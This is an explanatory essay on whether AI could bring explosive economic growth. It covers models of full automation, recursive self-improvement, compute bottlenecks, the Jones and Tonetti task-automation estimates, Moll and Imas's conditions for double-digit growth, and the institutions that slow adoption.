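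Korinek and colleagues, whose paper Anthropic's research institute published in September 2026, describe three scenarios in which US GDP grows by 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent in the year to January 2030. Each figure is the growth that would follow from a set of assumptions, not a claim about what will happen. The paper gives no probabilities for the scenarios, so 15.4 percent is not Anthropic's forecast.

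For comparison, US growth reached about 5 percent a year in the internet boom of the late 1990s. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle likens the extreme scenario to China's rise. That comparison understates the scenario, because China averaged roughly 10 percent a year even in its fastest decades.

The extreme scenario assumes that AI is widely used, greatly reduces costs and creates no new tasks for people. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the model, adds that such a future would probably require AI systems that improve themselves and firms that adopt them quickly. Some economists who reviewed the model considered the scenario a thought experiment. More than one reviewer thought the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress.

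Better technology accounts for less than half of the extra output in this scenario. TFP ends up 13 percent higher than it would be without AI, but GDP is 32 percent higher, mainly because investors add 56 percent more capital, such as data centres. The GDP gain would be 21 percent if capital were much harder to add, and 43 percent if firms could get all the capital they wanted at today's rate of return. Investment matters even more in models where machines do all the work.

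### Growth with and without a shortage of workers

Adding machines normally brings diminishing returns because there are only so many people to use them. Suppose each worker uses $300,000 of machines and buildings and produces $100,000 a year. People invest 18 percent of output, or $18,000 per worker. Each year 6 percent of the capital wears out, which is also $18,000. The investment only replaces what wears out, so output stays the same.

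Doubling the machines would temporarily raise output by 32 percent, to $132,000, and investment to about $24,000. But $36,000 of capital would wear out each year, so the stock would shrink back to its old size. Similarly, a carrier with two trucks for every driver would earn too little from the extra trucks to keep replacing them.

Now suppose that a machine can do everything a worker does, including building and repairing other machines. Doubling the number of machines then doubles output. The growth rate is

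$$g = s\,\frac{Y}{K} - \delta$$

where $s$ is the share of output that people invest, $Y/K$ is yearly output per dollar of capital, and $\delta$ is the share of capital that wears out. Before full automation, $Y/K$ falls as capital piles up, until growth stops. After it, $Y/K$ stays the same however much the economy builds, so growth can continue without any new technology.

The economy's growth rate depends on the price of a machine that replaces one worker. In the table, the other numbers are the same as in the example, and firms split their spending between these machines and ordinary capital in the best proportion. The growth rates apply once machine workers far outnumber people.

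| Price of a machine worker | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth if people invest 18% | Growth if people invest 36% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $0.33 | about 0 | 5.8% |
| $50,000 | $0.50 | 3.0% | 11.9% |
| $25,000 | $0.76 | 7.6% | 21.2% |
| $10,000 | $1.31 | 17.6% | 41.1% |
| $5,000 | $1.98 | 29.7% | 65.4% |

If machines cost $100,000, full automation raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, unless people also invest more. Double-digit growth therefore requires machines that are cheap as well as capable.

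Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) used a model of this kind in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They estimated that an AI worker would cost about $15,000, based on the cost of AI chips and an estimate of how much computation the human brain does. With 20 percent of output invested, their model gives growth of about 30 percent a year. That is more than the table implies, because they treated wear as negligible and set labour's share at 70 percent.

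The price of AI workers is very uncertain. If the brain's computation is at the high end of estimates, an AI worker costs ten times as much, and explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 chip prices. The forecasters expected those prices to keep halving about every two and a half years. They left out the cost of robot bodies, which most loading-dock work would require.

In a review of the research, the economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically. Some estimates are much smaller. The research organisation RAND compared a world where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them completely. Annual growth was on average 3.8 percentage points higher in the second world, which RAND treats as an upper bound.

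The table also assumes that a dollar invested this year produces output next year, but permits, grid connections and construction often take longer. If every investment took two more years to start producing, growth in the 18 percent column would drop from 7.6 to about 6 percent in the $25,000 row, and from 29.7 to about 19 percent in the $5,000 row. Erdil and Besiroglu tested delays in their model and called the loss minor. In this example, the loss is largest where growth is fastest, and it lasts as long as the delays do. So when growth comes from reinvestment, slow institutions can lower the growth rate even if machines can do every task.

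Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that growth could be explosive for a while even if people keep some of the work. If σ is 0.5 and workers can move freely, automating 90 percent of tasks makes output 100 times as large under the weak-link formula. That is growth of 58 percent a year if it happens over ten years, but only 4.7 percent a year if it takes a century. They consider this their weakest argument, partly because it treats the output of automated tasks as unlimited. If AI only let us do ten times as much of each task, output could rise at most tenfold.

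### Machines that also produce ideas

If machines can do research as well as produce goods, technology improves as their number grows, so output per dollar of capital rises and growth speeds up.

The researcher Tom Davidson argued in a 2021 report, which Erdil and Besiroglu summarise, that growth accelerated for most of history because higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This loop broke around 1900, when rising incomes stopped leading to larger families. AI that can replace workers could restart it, because people can use extra output to build more AI researchers. Davidson tentatively estimated a 30 percent chance that growth will exceed 30 percent a year this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

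Whether growth accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu take an estimate for the US economy that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by a factor of $2^{0.32}$, or about 25 percent. Suppose that doubling all the machines, including those that do research, also doubles production directly. Output then rises about two and a half times, and reinvesting it makes the next doubling of machines come sooner. In general, growth accelerates if

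$$\beta + 0.32 > 1$$

where $\beta$ measures how much output responds to more machines when technology stays the same. At $\beta = 1$, doubling the machines doubles output. The condition holds as long as $\beta$ is above 0.68, which allows for quite strong diminishing returns.

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. Other economists have largely accepted the mechanism since then. Moll and Imas, who doubt it will operate soon, agree that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits, and that a textbook model can produce explosive growth from assumptions that look innocuous. The research group Epoch AI, where Erdil and Besiroglu worked on their paper, later built a larger model called GATE. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in GATE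 surged more easily than expected. But Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate remains untested, since machines still cannot do most physical work.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) later extended the theory in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Their model includes two feedback loops. Progress in each research field helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation where software research is fully automated, along with 5 percent of the work in other sectors, growth rises without limit within six years.

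Korinek co-wrote both this paper and Anthropic's scenarios, in which research adds very little. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI. The scenarios assume research still depends on physical work such as experiments, and they leave out part of the feedback from research to further automation. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound.

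### Does AI already speed up its own improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for a process in which AI helps produce better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when it would keep accelerating without any more chips or human researchers. It does so if three numbers multiply to more than one:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research gain from better AI} \times \text{AI gain from better algorithms} > 1$$

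The return to research is the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing to reach a given level of ability. It has roughly tripled each year, and so have laboratories' staff and research computing, so the return is about 1. The third number is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' results on many tests into one score. A tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to that score, which makes the third number 6.5.

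The middle number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research more than about 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points between early 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. The company's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 percent per point, so the loop was too weak to sustain itself over that period.

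It does seem to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that runs AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort has probably grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. Unless algorithms have also improved faster, the threshold is now higher than 15 percent.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) splits AI progress into two parts. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI does on those tasks per unit of computing. Acceleration needs both to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

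Tadepalli measures each as a return, which has to exceed 1. The capability return is 3.45. The efficiency return is 1.07, so doubling research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed for the next doubling. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are noisy and come from past AI development. Better measurements of efficiency alone would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the result.

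The two papers are compatible because Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI has recently helped researchers, while Tadepalli asks whether past rates of progress would eventually be enough. Neither result would guarantee rapid economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI could become very good at writing faster software while making little progress at messier work. Faster progress limited to code and mathematics would do little for a warehouse, at least until it led to better robots.

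### Can researchers make up for a shortage of computing?

AI research relies on experiments run on chips, so computing may limit it much as docks limit trucking. If so, millions of AI agents doing research on today's chips would spend most of their time waiting. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing. They collected 27 yearly observations from four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024.

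Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If a laboratory responds by using far more computing per researcher, the two are easy to substitute and σ is high. Whitfill and Wu estimated this from

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

where $K$ is research computing, $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ is their pay and $r$ is the price of computing. They got a σ of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

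Their other specification assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the newest models, so each experiment needs more computing as those models grow. This specification gives an estimate of −0.10 for σ. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are no use without extra experiments.

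The same facts can support both answers. Suppose, as a simplified example, that computing becomes ten times cheaper, the newest models need 100 times as much of it, and a laboratory with the same staff and pay buys 100 times as much. Measured in computing, use rose a hundredfold when the price fell tenfold, so σ is 2. Measured in large experiments, the laboratory runs the same number as before even though each now costs ten times as much, so σ is 0. Which value is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and spending data cannot settle that.

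| Data used | σ, computing and labour | σ, large experiments and labour |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only (16) | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only (11) | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All 27, with computing priced differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 is below 1 and the main estimate is above it. The data are also thin. Based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

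If σ is above 1, AI researchers could keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips, as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, they could do so only if each discovery made the next one easier, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Tadepalli's model can't show which case holds, because it leaves out the computing that experiments use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, which would be a much better test but expensive.

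More chips would ease the shortage, and AI that raises economic output also provides money for more computing. This feedback loop depends on factories and power plants. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours expects such loops to take five to 20 years, compared with a few months for software alone.

### What the takeoff camp says about slow institutions

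Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation might delay AI's economic effects. Governments could restrict the training of large AI models, forbid AI to work unsupervised in courts and hospitals, or use intellectual property law to keep training data from developers. But Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

Some forecasters expect regulation to give way mainly because the potential gains are so large. If a technology could multiply output many times over, firms and governments would have strong reasons to repeal or get around the rules that limit it. A country that held back would also risk falling behind its rivals militarily, so any agreement to slow down would probably be incomplete. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such an agreement to work like nuclear arms control, which has not stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. Enforcement would also get harder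 as better algorithms and cheaper chips let more people train powerful models.

Their historical example is England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and the government eventually gave up the policy.

Smuggling worked because the technology could be carried across a border. It can't get around a warehouse's limited receiving hours or a union contract that bars driverless cranes at a port. Someone who controls an obstacle like these also has little incentive to remove it if they receive none of the gain, even when the whole country would gain a lot. Others could pay that person to change. Arranging the payment may not be worth the trouble for a gain of a few percent, but it almost certainly would be for a tenfold gain.

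## How long could the last unautomated tasks hold growth down?

Forecasts of explosive growth assume that machines will eventually do every task that output depends on. Growth could take off in the 2030s if that takes ten years, but few people alive today will see it if it takes a century. Jones and Tonetti built a model to estimate when the change will happen and fitted it to US data going back to 1950. They marked their draft of 29 March 2026 as preliminary, and the National Bureau of Economic Research issued a newer version in November.

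### Which tasks do machines take over first?

Suppose all of an economy's tasks are lined up by how well they suit machines compared with people, with the best suited at the front. In freight, adding up invoices would be near the front, highway driving further back, and tying down an awkward load further back still. Machines do every task up to some point in the line, and people do the rest.

At the dividing point, a machine and a worker cost the same:

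$$Q^{\theta} f(i) = \frac{r}{w}$$

Here $i$ is the task's place in the line, $f(i)$ is how well it suits machines, and $Q$ is the economy's stock of ideas. The exponent θ measures how much more new ideas help machines than people. As before, $r$ is the cost of renting a machine and $w$ is the wage. The dividing point moves back when new ideas improve the machines. It also moves back when wages rise faster than the cost of machines, because even a mediocre machine may then be cheaper than a worker.

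Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. In an average year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did. At that pace, the human share would halve every 41 years, and people would still do about 8 percent of tasks in 2075.

The model lets the pace increase. A fixed share of output pays for research, which adds to the stock of ideas. In the main version, each 1 percent rise in that stock makes machines 4.1 percent more productive at their tasks but people only 0.5 percent more productive. Better machines take over more tasks, output rises, and the extra output pays for more research. But ideas also get harder to find as the stock grows. Once it has doubled, the economy must spend eight times as much on research to keep the stock growing at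 the same rate.

### How much did automation contribute in the past?

To set the numbers, Jones and Tonetti first split up past growth. TFP in US private business grew by an average of 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023:

$$\underbrace{1.2}_{\text{TFP growth}} \approx \underbrace{-0.1}_{\text{people and other sources}} + \underbrace{0.35}_{\text{capital's share}} \times \underbrace{3.6}_{\text{machines' lead}}$$

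The last number is how much faster machines improved at their tasks than people did at theirs, in percentage points a year. It applies only to the part of the economy that uses machines, so the paper multiplies it by capital's share of income.

The −0.1 looks odd because it implies that people hardly got better at anything. It comes from a measure of labour productivity that grew by 2.3 percent a year. When machines take over a task, the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises output per worker. With σ at 0.3, that effect alone adds about 2.4 points a year, which leaves nothing for people's own improvement. The official data already exclude the effect of more schooling. The paper also gives the example of inverting a matrix without a computer, at which a graduate today would probably be little better than a graduate in 1950.

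The calculation assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks where labour is expensive. That fits the common observation that machines are often good at work people find hard, such as long calculations, but bad at walking and handling objects, which people find easy. It may also explain why unloading a trailer has stayed a human job for so long.

These numbers explain the paper's estimate that stopping automation in 1950 would have removed at least 87 percent of later TFP growth. Machines would have kept improving, but only at the third of tasks they already did. As those tasks got cheaper, they would have taken a shrinking share of income, and capital's share in 2023 would have been close to zero instead of 42 percent. By then, the machines' 3.6-point lead would have added almost nothing to growth. The estimate assumes that inventors would have improved machines just as fast without being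 able to give them new work, which is unlikely.

### Three ways the story could end

Past data cannot show whether machines will ever be able to do the last unautomated tasks, so Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities. They run each simulation twice, first assuming that AI continues the historical pattern, then assuming that machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, where their lead over people grew by 9.5 points a year.

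| The last tasks | Capital's share of income | AI continues past patterns | Whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task by some date | Rises to 100% | Growth explodes, but not before about 2100 | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| The human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Settles at about 36% | Growth climbs very slowly towards 19% a year | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
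| People always do 3% of tasks | Falls to zero | Growth eventually sinks to 0.5% a year | Growth speeds up, then sinks to 0.5% a year |

In the first run, growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent above the old trend. The three cases are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from GDP figures within their working lifetime whether growth would end in an explosion or in stagnation.

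The second run is much faster. Growth passes 6 percent in 2030 and nearly reaches 10 percent in 2040, when people are 2.4 times as rich as the old trend implies. Infinite income is impossible, so reaching it only marks the date when the equations stop making sense. The dates are too early, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the long-run trend. If the break with the past begins ten years later, the explosion should come about ten years later.

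The 19 percent in the middle row is much less certain than it looks. The strength of the feedback loop is a single number, Φ. When total output rises by 1 percent, the research and automation this pays for eventually raise output per person by Φ percent. If Φ is below 1, long-run growth in output per person is

$$g = \frac{\Phi\, n}{1-\Phi}$$

where $n$ is population growth, which they set at 1 percent a year. The main version has a Φ of 0.95, hence 19 percent. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9 percent, and anything above 1 gives an explosion. If capital's long-run share of income were 38 percent instead of 36, Φ would already be slightly above 1. So the model is a poor guide to the 23rd century. The slow start is more robust, because it comes mostly from how long people's tasks take to disappear.

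### How much depends on a chatbot's answers

Nobody has kept records of which tasks firms automated in which decade, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this. The tool listed essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could in principle do, and estimated how far firms had automated each one at different dates. The average of these estimates gives the share of tasks that machines did at each date.

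The chatbot's answers may well be wrong. For instance, a forklift moves the pallets but a person drives it, so it's unclear how automated unloading is. The authors plan to repeat the queries many times and calculate the margin of error. Repetition would catch random mistakes, but it would miss an error that the chatbot makes every time, such as counting a task as automated once machines do the most visible part.

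Halving the automation rate shrinks machines' lead over people from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and nearly all past growth then comes from people and other sources. The paper doesn't report the effect of freezing automation in this case. By its formula, freezing automation would remove at least about 3 percent of TFP growth, compared with at least 87 percent in the main version. The claim that automation drove most past growth therefore depends heavily on the chatbot having been roughly right.

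The forecasts are also sensitive to the automation rate. By the paper's rule of thumb for Φ, halving that rate while keeping the other numbers the same gives a Φ of about 0.57 and long-run growth of 1.3 percent a year. If the missing growth came instead from ideas that make people more productive, Φ would hardly change. The data don't show which is true.

The results have also changed between versions. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, attributes "around half" of past growth to automation. Jones's slides from May show growth in the fast run reaching 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040, up from about 6 and 10 percent in March. Such changes are normal for a working paper, but they are a reason to trust the general shape of the results more than any particular date.

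### Does the model leave out what is new about AI?

Coey argues that little in the model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. He accepts it as a way of measuring past automation but doubts it will change the minds of people who expect rapid growth.

One of his objections is that new ideas in the model help machines at every task in fixed proportions, whereas real inventors would concentrate on a bottleneck such as unloading. This is partly answered by the historical automation rate, which already reflects inventors' efforts to automate expensive tasks. But as the remaining human tasks take a larger share of spending, the reward for automating them should grow, and the model does not include the extra research this would attract.

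He also points out that the model assumes research will work as it did in the past. AI may help scientists combine earlier findings and choose better experiments. In the March draft, doubling research spending eventually raises the stock of ideas by 26 percent. If AI raised that to 41 percent, Φ would be about 1.4 and growth would eventually explode. However, the paper has a rough formula for the date:

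$$\text{years until explosion} = \frac{1}{(\Phi - 1)\,g}$$

Starting from 2 percent growth, the formula gives more than a century until growth explodes. It tends to underestimate the time, giving 23 years for the computer-industry run, which takes nearly 40 in the full simulation. Better research alone would therefore make an explosion more likely, but it would still be far off. For growth to explode soon, machines would have to take over tasks much faster.

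AI is more general than earlier machines. A power loom could only weave, whereas the same AI system can write code, check a contract and book a loading dock. Coey suggests adding to the model "digital workers" whose number would grow with investment in AI. This could also make the switch from people to machines matter more. The switch adds nothing to output in the model, but it would bring a large gain if AI suddenly became much cheaper than people at many tasks.

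A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor makes the case about generality most directly. The blogger expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The post argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour, and that nearly all of the disagreement with Jones is about when such robots will arrive. The historical data in the paper end between 2017 and 2023, so they reflect little or none of the recent progress.

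The blogger's main evidence is a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the longest software task that AI can complete on its own half of the time. *AI与我们的经济未来* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese translation of Jones's journal essay, gives this length as about 11 minutes in June 2024 and 12 hours by mid-2026. Jones accepts these figures, so someone can believe in very fast progress at cognitive work and still expect weak links to delay growth. He has worked for Anthropic since 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford, though the company approached him only after he had finished the essay.

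But METR measures software work, and the blogger extends the trend to physical tasks. The argument is that robots' software can now learn about as well as people can and mainly needs more computing and data, which leaves fairly ordinary hardware problems. That may be right, but capable robots also have to be produced in large numbers. If factories made 100,000 in 2030 and doubled production every year, annual output would pass 10 million in 2037 and reach about 100 million in 2040. Growth of 30 percent by 2040 is possible on that schedule, but with little room for delay. Jones cites self-driving cars as a warning, because more than 20 years have passed since the 2005 race for driverless vehicles organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

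The blogger's dispute with Jones is mainly about capability, unlike most of the disagreement in the survey by Karger and colleagues, so it is easier to settle. If robots can do most warehouse and construction work in the early 2030s, the historical automation rate will have been a bad guide.

### Which human work does growth depend on?

Jones and Tonetti expect that people may go on for decades teaching kindergarten, doing electrical work, comforting patients with dementia at night, negotiating delicate deals and playing professional sport. Their model treats every task as essential, but a shortage of electricians would limit how many factories an economy could add, while a shortage of professional athletes would not.

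In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo separates work that growth depends on from work that growth can do without. Assuming that computing power can eventually do all economically valuable work, he concludes that firms will automate everything growth depends on. People may keep some of the other work, but output will grow with the stock of computing, and the share of income that goes to wages will shrink toward zero. On this view, the last human tasks would not hold growth down, because growth would not depend on them.

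Whether this also applies to measured GDP depends on what people buy. Suppose robots make nearly everything, but parents still want human teachers. Factories can keep expanding without those teachers. But if families spend a growing share of their income on teaching as goods get cheaper, the Baumol effect still slows measured growth.

The assumption that computing can do all essential work may also be wrong. Software can plan a delivery, but a person or machine still has to lift the boxes and repair the truck. If even one such task stays essential and nobody builds a machine for it, growth again settles at the rate at which people themselves become more productive, though that could exceed the 0.5 percent a year in the model. Coey notes that workers and machines often do a task together, so better tools might keep raising workers' productivity even on tasks machines can't do alone.

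Some limits on growth do not come from human work. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources. The Jones and Tonetti model includes only capital and labour, so once machines do every task, nothing else in the model can run short. In practice, machines need sites, metals and energy, and even driverless trucks need space on the road. The Bayesian Investor post also predicts that weak links will remain after 2030, but that they will be more like energy than labour.

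### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas approach the question from the other direction. They list what models of explosive growth take for granted. In their view, all five of these conditions must hold for double-digit growth within the next 10 to 15 years:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
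4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

If each of the five conditions had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 17 percent. The true chance would be higher because the conditions are linked, since AI that can automate research would probably speed up automation elsewhere too.

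The Jones and Tonetti simulations bear on the first condition. In them, growth does not reach 10 percent until about 2040, even if the whole economy starts behaving like the computer industry in 2020.

The second condition matters because GDP growth weights each product by its share of spending. If automated goods make up half of spending and their output grows by 20 percent a year, they add ten percentage points to growth. If falling prices cut their share to a fifth, the same 20 percent adds only four. Moll and Imas expect spending to move towards messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and what they call relational goods, which people value partly because a person provides them.

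### Who would buy the output?

The third condition is about demand. Moll and Imas argue that AI differs from a million new workers. One difference is that new workers spend their wages on housing and food, while the income from AI agents' work goes to the agents' owners. Owners of capital tend to save more of their income than workers do.

As an illustration, suppose workers spend 95 percent of their income and owners spend 40 percent. In one year, AI lets firms produce 15 percent more, while total wages fall:

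| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Output that firms can produce | 100 | 115 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 55 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 60 |
| Consumer spending | 73 | 76 |
| Investment needed to buy the rest | 27 | 39 |

Firms would have to raise investment by about 44 percent in one year. If they didn't, some of the output would go unsold, and they would have less reason to automate further. But explosive growth requires very high investment anyway, so building the data centres and robot factories that make growth possible could also absorb the output. Demand becomes a problem when firms hesitate to invest, perhaps because they doubt that anyone will buy what the new factories make.

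Governments can also fix a shortage of demand more easily than a shortage of electricians, because they can tax owners and pay households. Jones notes that a world where AI changes everything would have an enormous income to share. *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, a 2024 Bank for International Settlements paper by Aldasoro and colleagues, presents a model in which AI at first lowers inflation if households and firms do not expect higher productivity, and spending catches up later. Weak demand is therefore more likely to delay growth than to cap it, though a delay of several years would be enough to violate Moll and Imas's third condition within their 10-to-15-year period.

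### What a broken link costs

Weak links also make an economy vulnerable, which is why the fourth condition matters. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports Jones and Tonetti's finding that if tasks worth 1 percent of GDP become ten times as productive, output rises by less than 1 percent, but if they become a tenth as productive, output immediately falls by 68 percent.

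The size of the fall depends on σ. The 68 percent fall matches a σ of 0.2, the value in the later version of the paper that the Bayesian Investor post discusses. At 0.3 the fall would be 39 percent, and at 0.5 it would be 8 percent. These figures assume that workers and machines have had no time to move to the damaged task. If they could move at once, the fall at a σ of 0.2 would be about 6 percent.

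A 68 percent fall that lasted a week would reduce a year's output by about 1.3 percent, so cyber incidents would have to be long or frequent to turn double-digit growth into single digits by themselves. Failures can also make firms more cautious. Neely describes how a newly installed router at one radio facility in Arkansas set off a nationwide halt to US flights in November 2026, although nobody had attacked it. A company that had just lost a day's business to a similar failure might keep people on a task that software could do.

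### Is the fifth condition necessary?

Explosive technological progress, one of the conditions on Moll and Imas's list, would help but may not be essential. In the simple model of machines that build other machines, growth reaches double digits with no new technology if a machine worker costs $10,000. Getting the price that low could take a lot of research, though, especially for robots, so explosive progress may still be necessary in practice.

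Moll and Imas suspect that people at AI companies expect too much growth partly because they extrapolate from their own surroundings, where software has already changed almost everything. Their bet against 15 percent growth by 2033 tests only the most extreme forecasts. They would win even if growth reached 12 percent, nearly three times their own baseline, or if it followed the Jones and Tonetti fast run, which puts it at about 7 percent in 2033. Even the forecast on the Bayesian Investor blog could still be right if they won, because robots that arrive in 2030 and take several years to build in large numbers could bring 30 percent growth by 2040.

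## Which institutions stand in the way, and can they be changed or bypassed?

A machine that can do a job may still need a permit, a contract that allows its use and a customer who will accept it. Institutions like these differ in who has to agree before they change, which largely determines whether AI can do their work, can help to change them or must wait for them to change.

### Who has to agree?

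A law or regulation changes only when a legislature, regulator or court decides to change it. For example, a truck with an empty cab can't follow the rule that requires setting out three warning triangles or a set of flares, according to the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. Flashing lights might warn traffic just as well, but the truck's developer can only collect evidence and wait for the regulator to decide.

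An organisation can change its own procedures, such as IKEA's four-year pilot of driverless trucks, without anyone else's consent. An AI agent could have done much of the pilot's work by analysing every trip overnight and simulating storms that had not happened yet. If the results had convinced IKEA's managers and Kodiak, they could have shortened the pilot immediately.

Changing a contract requires both sides to agree. Low detention fees give warehouses little reason to hire more crews, and the dockworkers' contract on the US East and Gulf coasts bars fully automated equipment until September 2030. An AI agent can easily work out terms that leave both sides better off, but it can't agree to them for the other side. If the union refuses, a terminal has to wait for the contract to expire.

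Some customers and voters also prefer a human. Driverless trucks have met public wariness and lawsuits (Chenoweth 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*). Much of that is probably worry about safety, which a good record could reduce, but a good record may not change the minds of people who want a person for their own sake. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* suggests that teaching may be largely about motivating students, and that health care combines emotional support with diagnosis. AI can take over the diagnosis, but it can't satisfy a patient who wants a person at the bedside, and that preference may not fade with time.

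### Sectors that can afford to be slow

Cowen is optimistic about the technology itself, but he expects AI to add only about half a percentage point to annual growth, a figure he calls very much a guess. After 30 years, that would leave people about 16 percent richer than if growth had continued at its old 2 percent rate.

His main reason is that government and subsidised sectors are slow. He told one AI specialist that sitting in on a university's faculty senate meeting would show this.

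People usually argue that competition will overcome institutional resistance, because a firm that uses AI badly loses customers to one that uses it well, and a start-up can organise itself around AI from its first day. That works in freight brokerage, where customers can switch brokers within a day. It works much less well for a public university or a hospital that gets most of its money from the government, which it does not lose by being slow. A start-up college also needs accreditation, usually from a body that existing colleges belong to.

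Cowen's best-known example is medicine. If AI produced ten times as many good drug ideas, the rate of approval would limit progress until the US Food and Drug Administration changed. AI could do part of the agency's job, such as checking a company's data and drafting the review. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover, seven to test in patients and one to review. Instant discovery would cut the total from twelve years to eight, and also making review instant would cut it to seven. Those seven years are spent giving patients the drug and seeing what happens. Ten times as many candidates would still help, because companies could test only the most promising ones and fewer would fail.

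The agency also has little reason to hurry. The public blames it for approving a harmful drug but rarely for delaying a good one, because few patients know which treatment they missed.

Cowen also argues that in some work the weakest performer limits what the whole team can achieve, as when basketball opponents keep attacking the worst defender. He expects people to become the weakest performers in teams that include AI, so smarter models will add little. But this also gives firms a reason to take people out of the process, as developers of driverless trucks are doing. The argument applies best where a person has to stay, for example to decide what the system should do or to take responsibility for it.

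### Permits, neighbours and class projects

The Gradient reports that the economist Eli Dourado doubts AI will bring a growth revolution, because housing, energy, transport and health care face regulation and require complicated physical work. These sectors make up more than a third of US GDP.

Competition between places may push institutions to change. A state that quickly approves homes and power lines attracts people and firms from one that doesn't, and countries that fall behind can copy the leaders. The historical evidence gives this only limited support. The Gradient cites research by Comin and Mestieri, who found that differences in how intensively countries used new technologies explain much of the difference in their incomes in the twentieth century. Many poor countries did not catch up, even though they had a great deal to gain. Housing is also hard to move, so a cheap flat in Texas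 doesn't help someone whose job is in San Francisco.

The takeoff camp expects rules to yield when the gains are large enough, but rules can survive large gains because the winners may be unable to compensate the losers. Suppose a block of flats would create $10 million of value beyond its cost, while 500 neighbours would each lose $4,000 through noise and lower house prices. The neighbours' losses total $2 million, so the developer could compensate them all and still do well. But that would take 500 separate agreements, and paying the officials instead would be bribery. The future tenants can't do much to help, because most of them live elsewhere and can't vote in the town, while the neighbours can attend every hearing.

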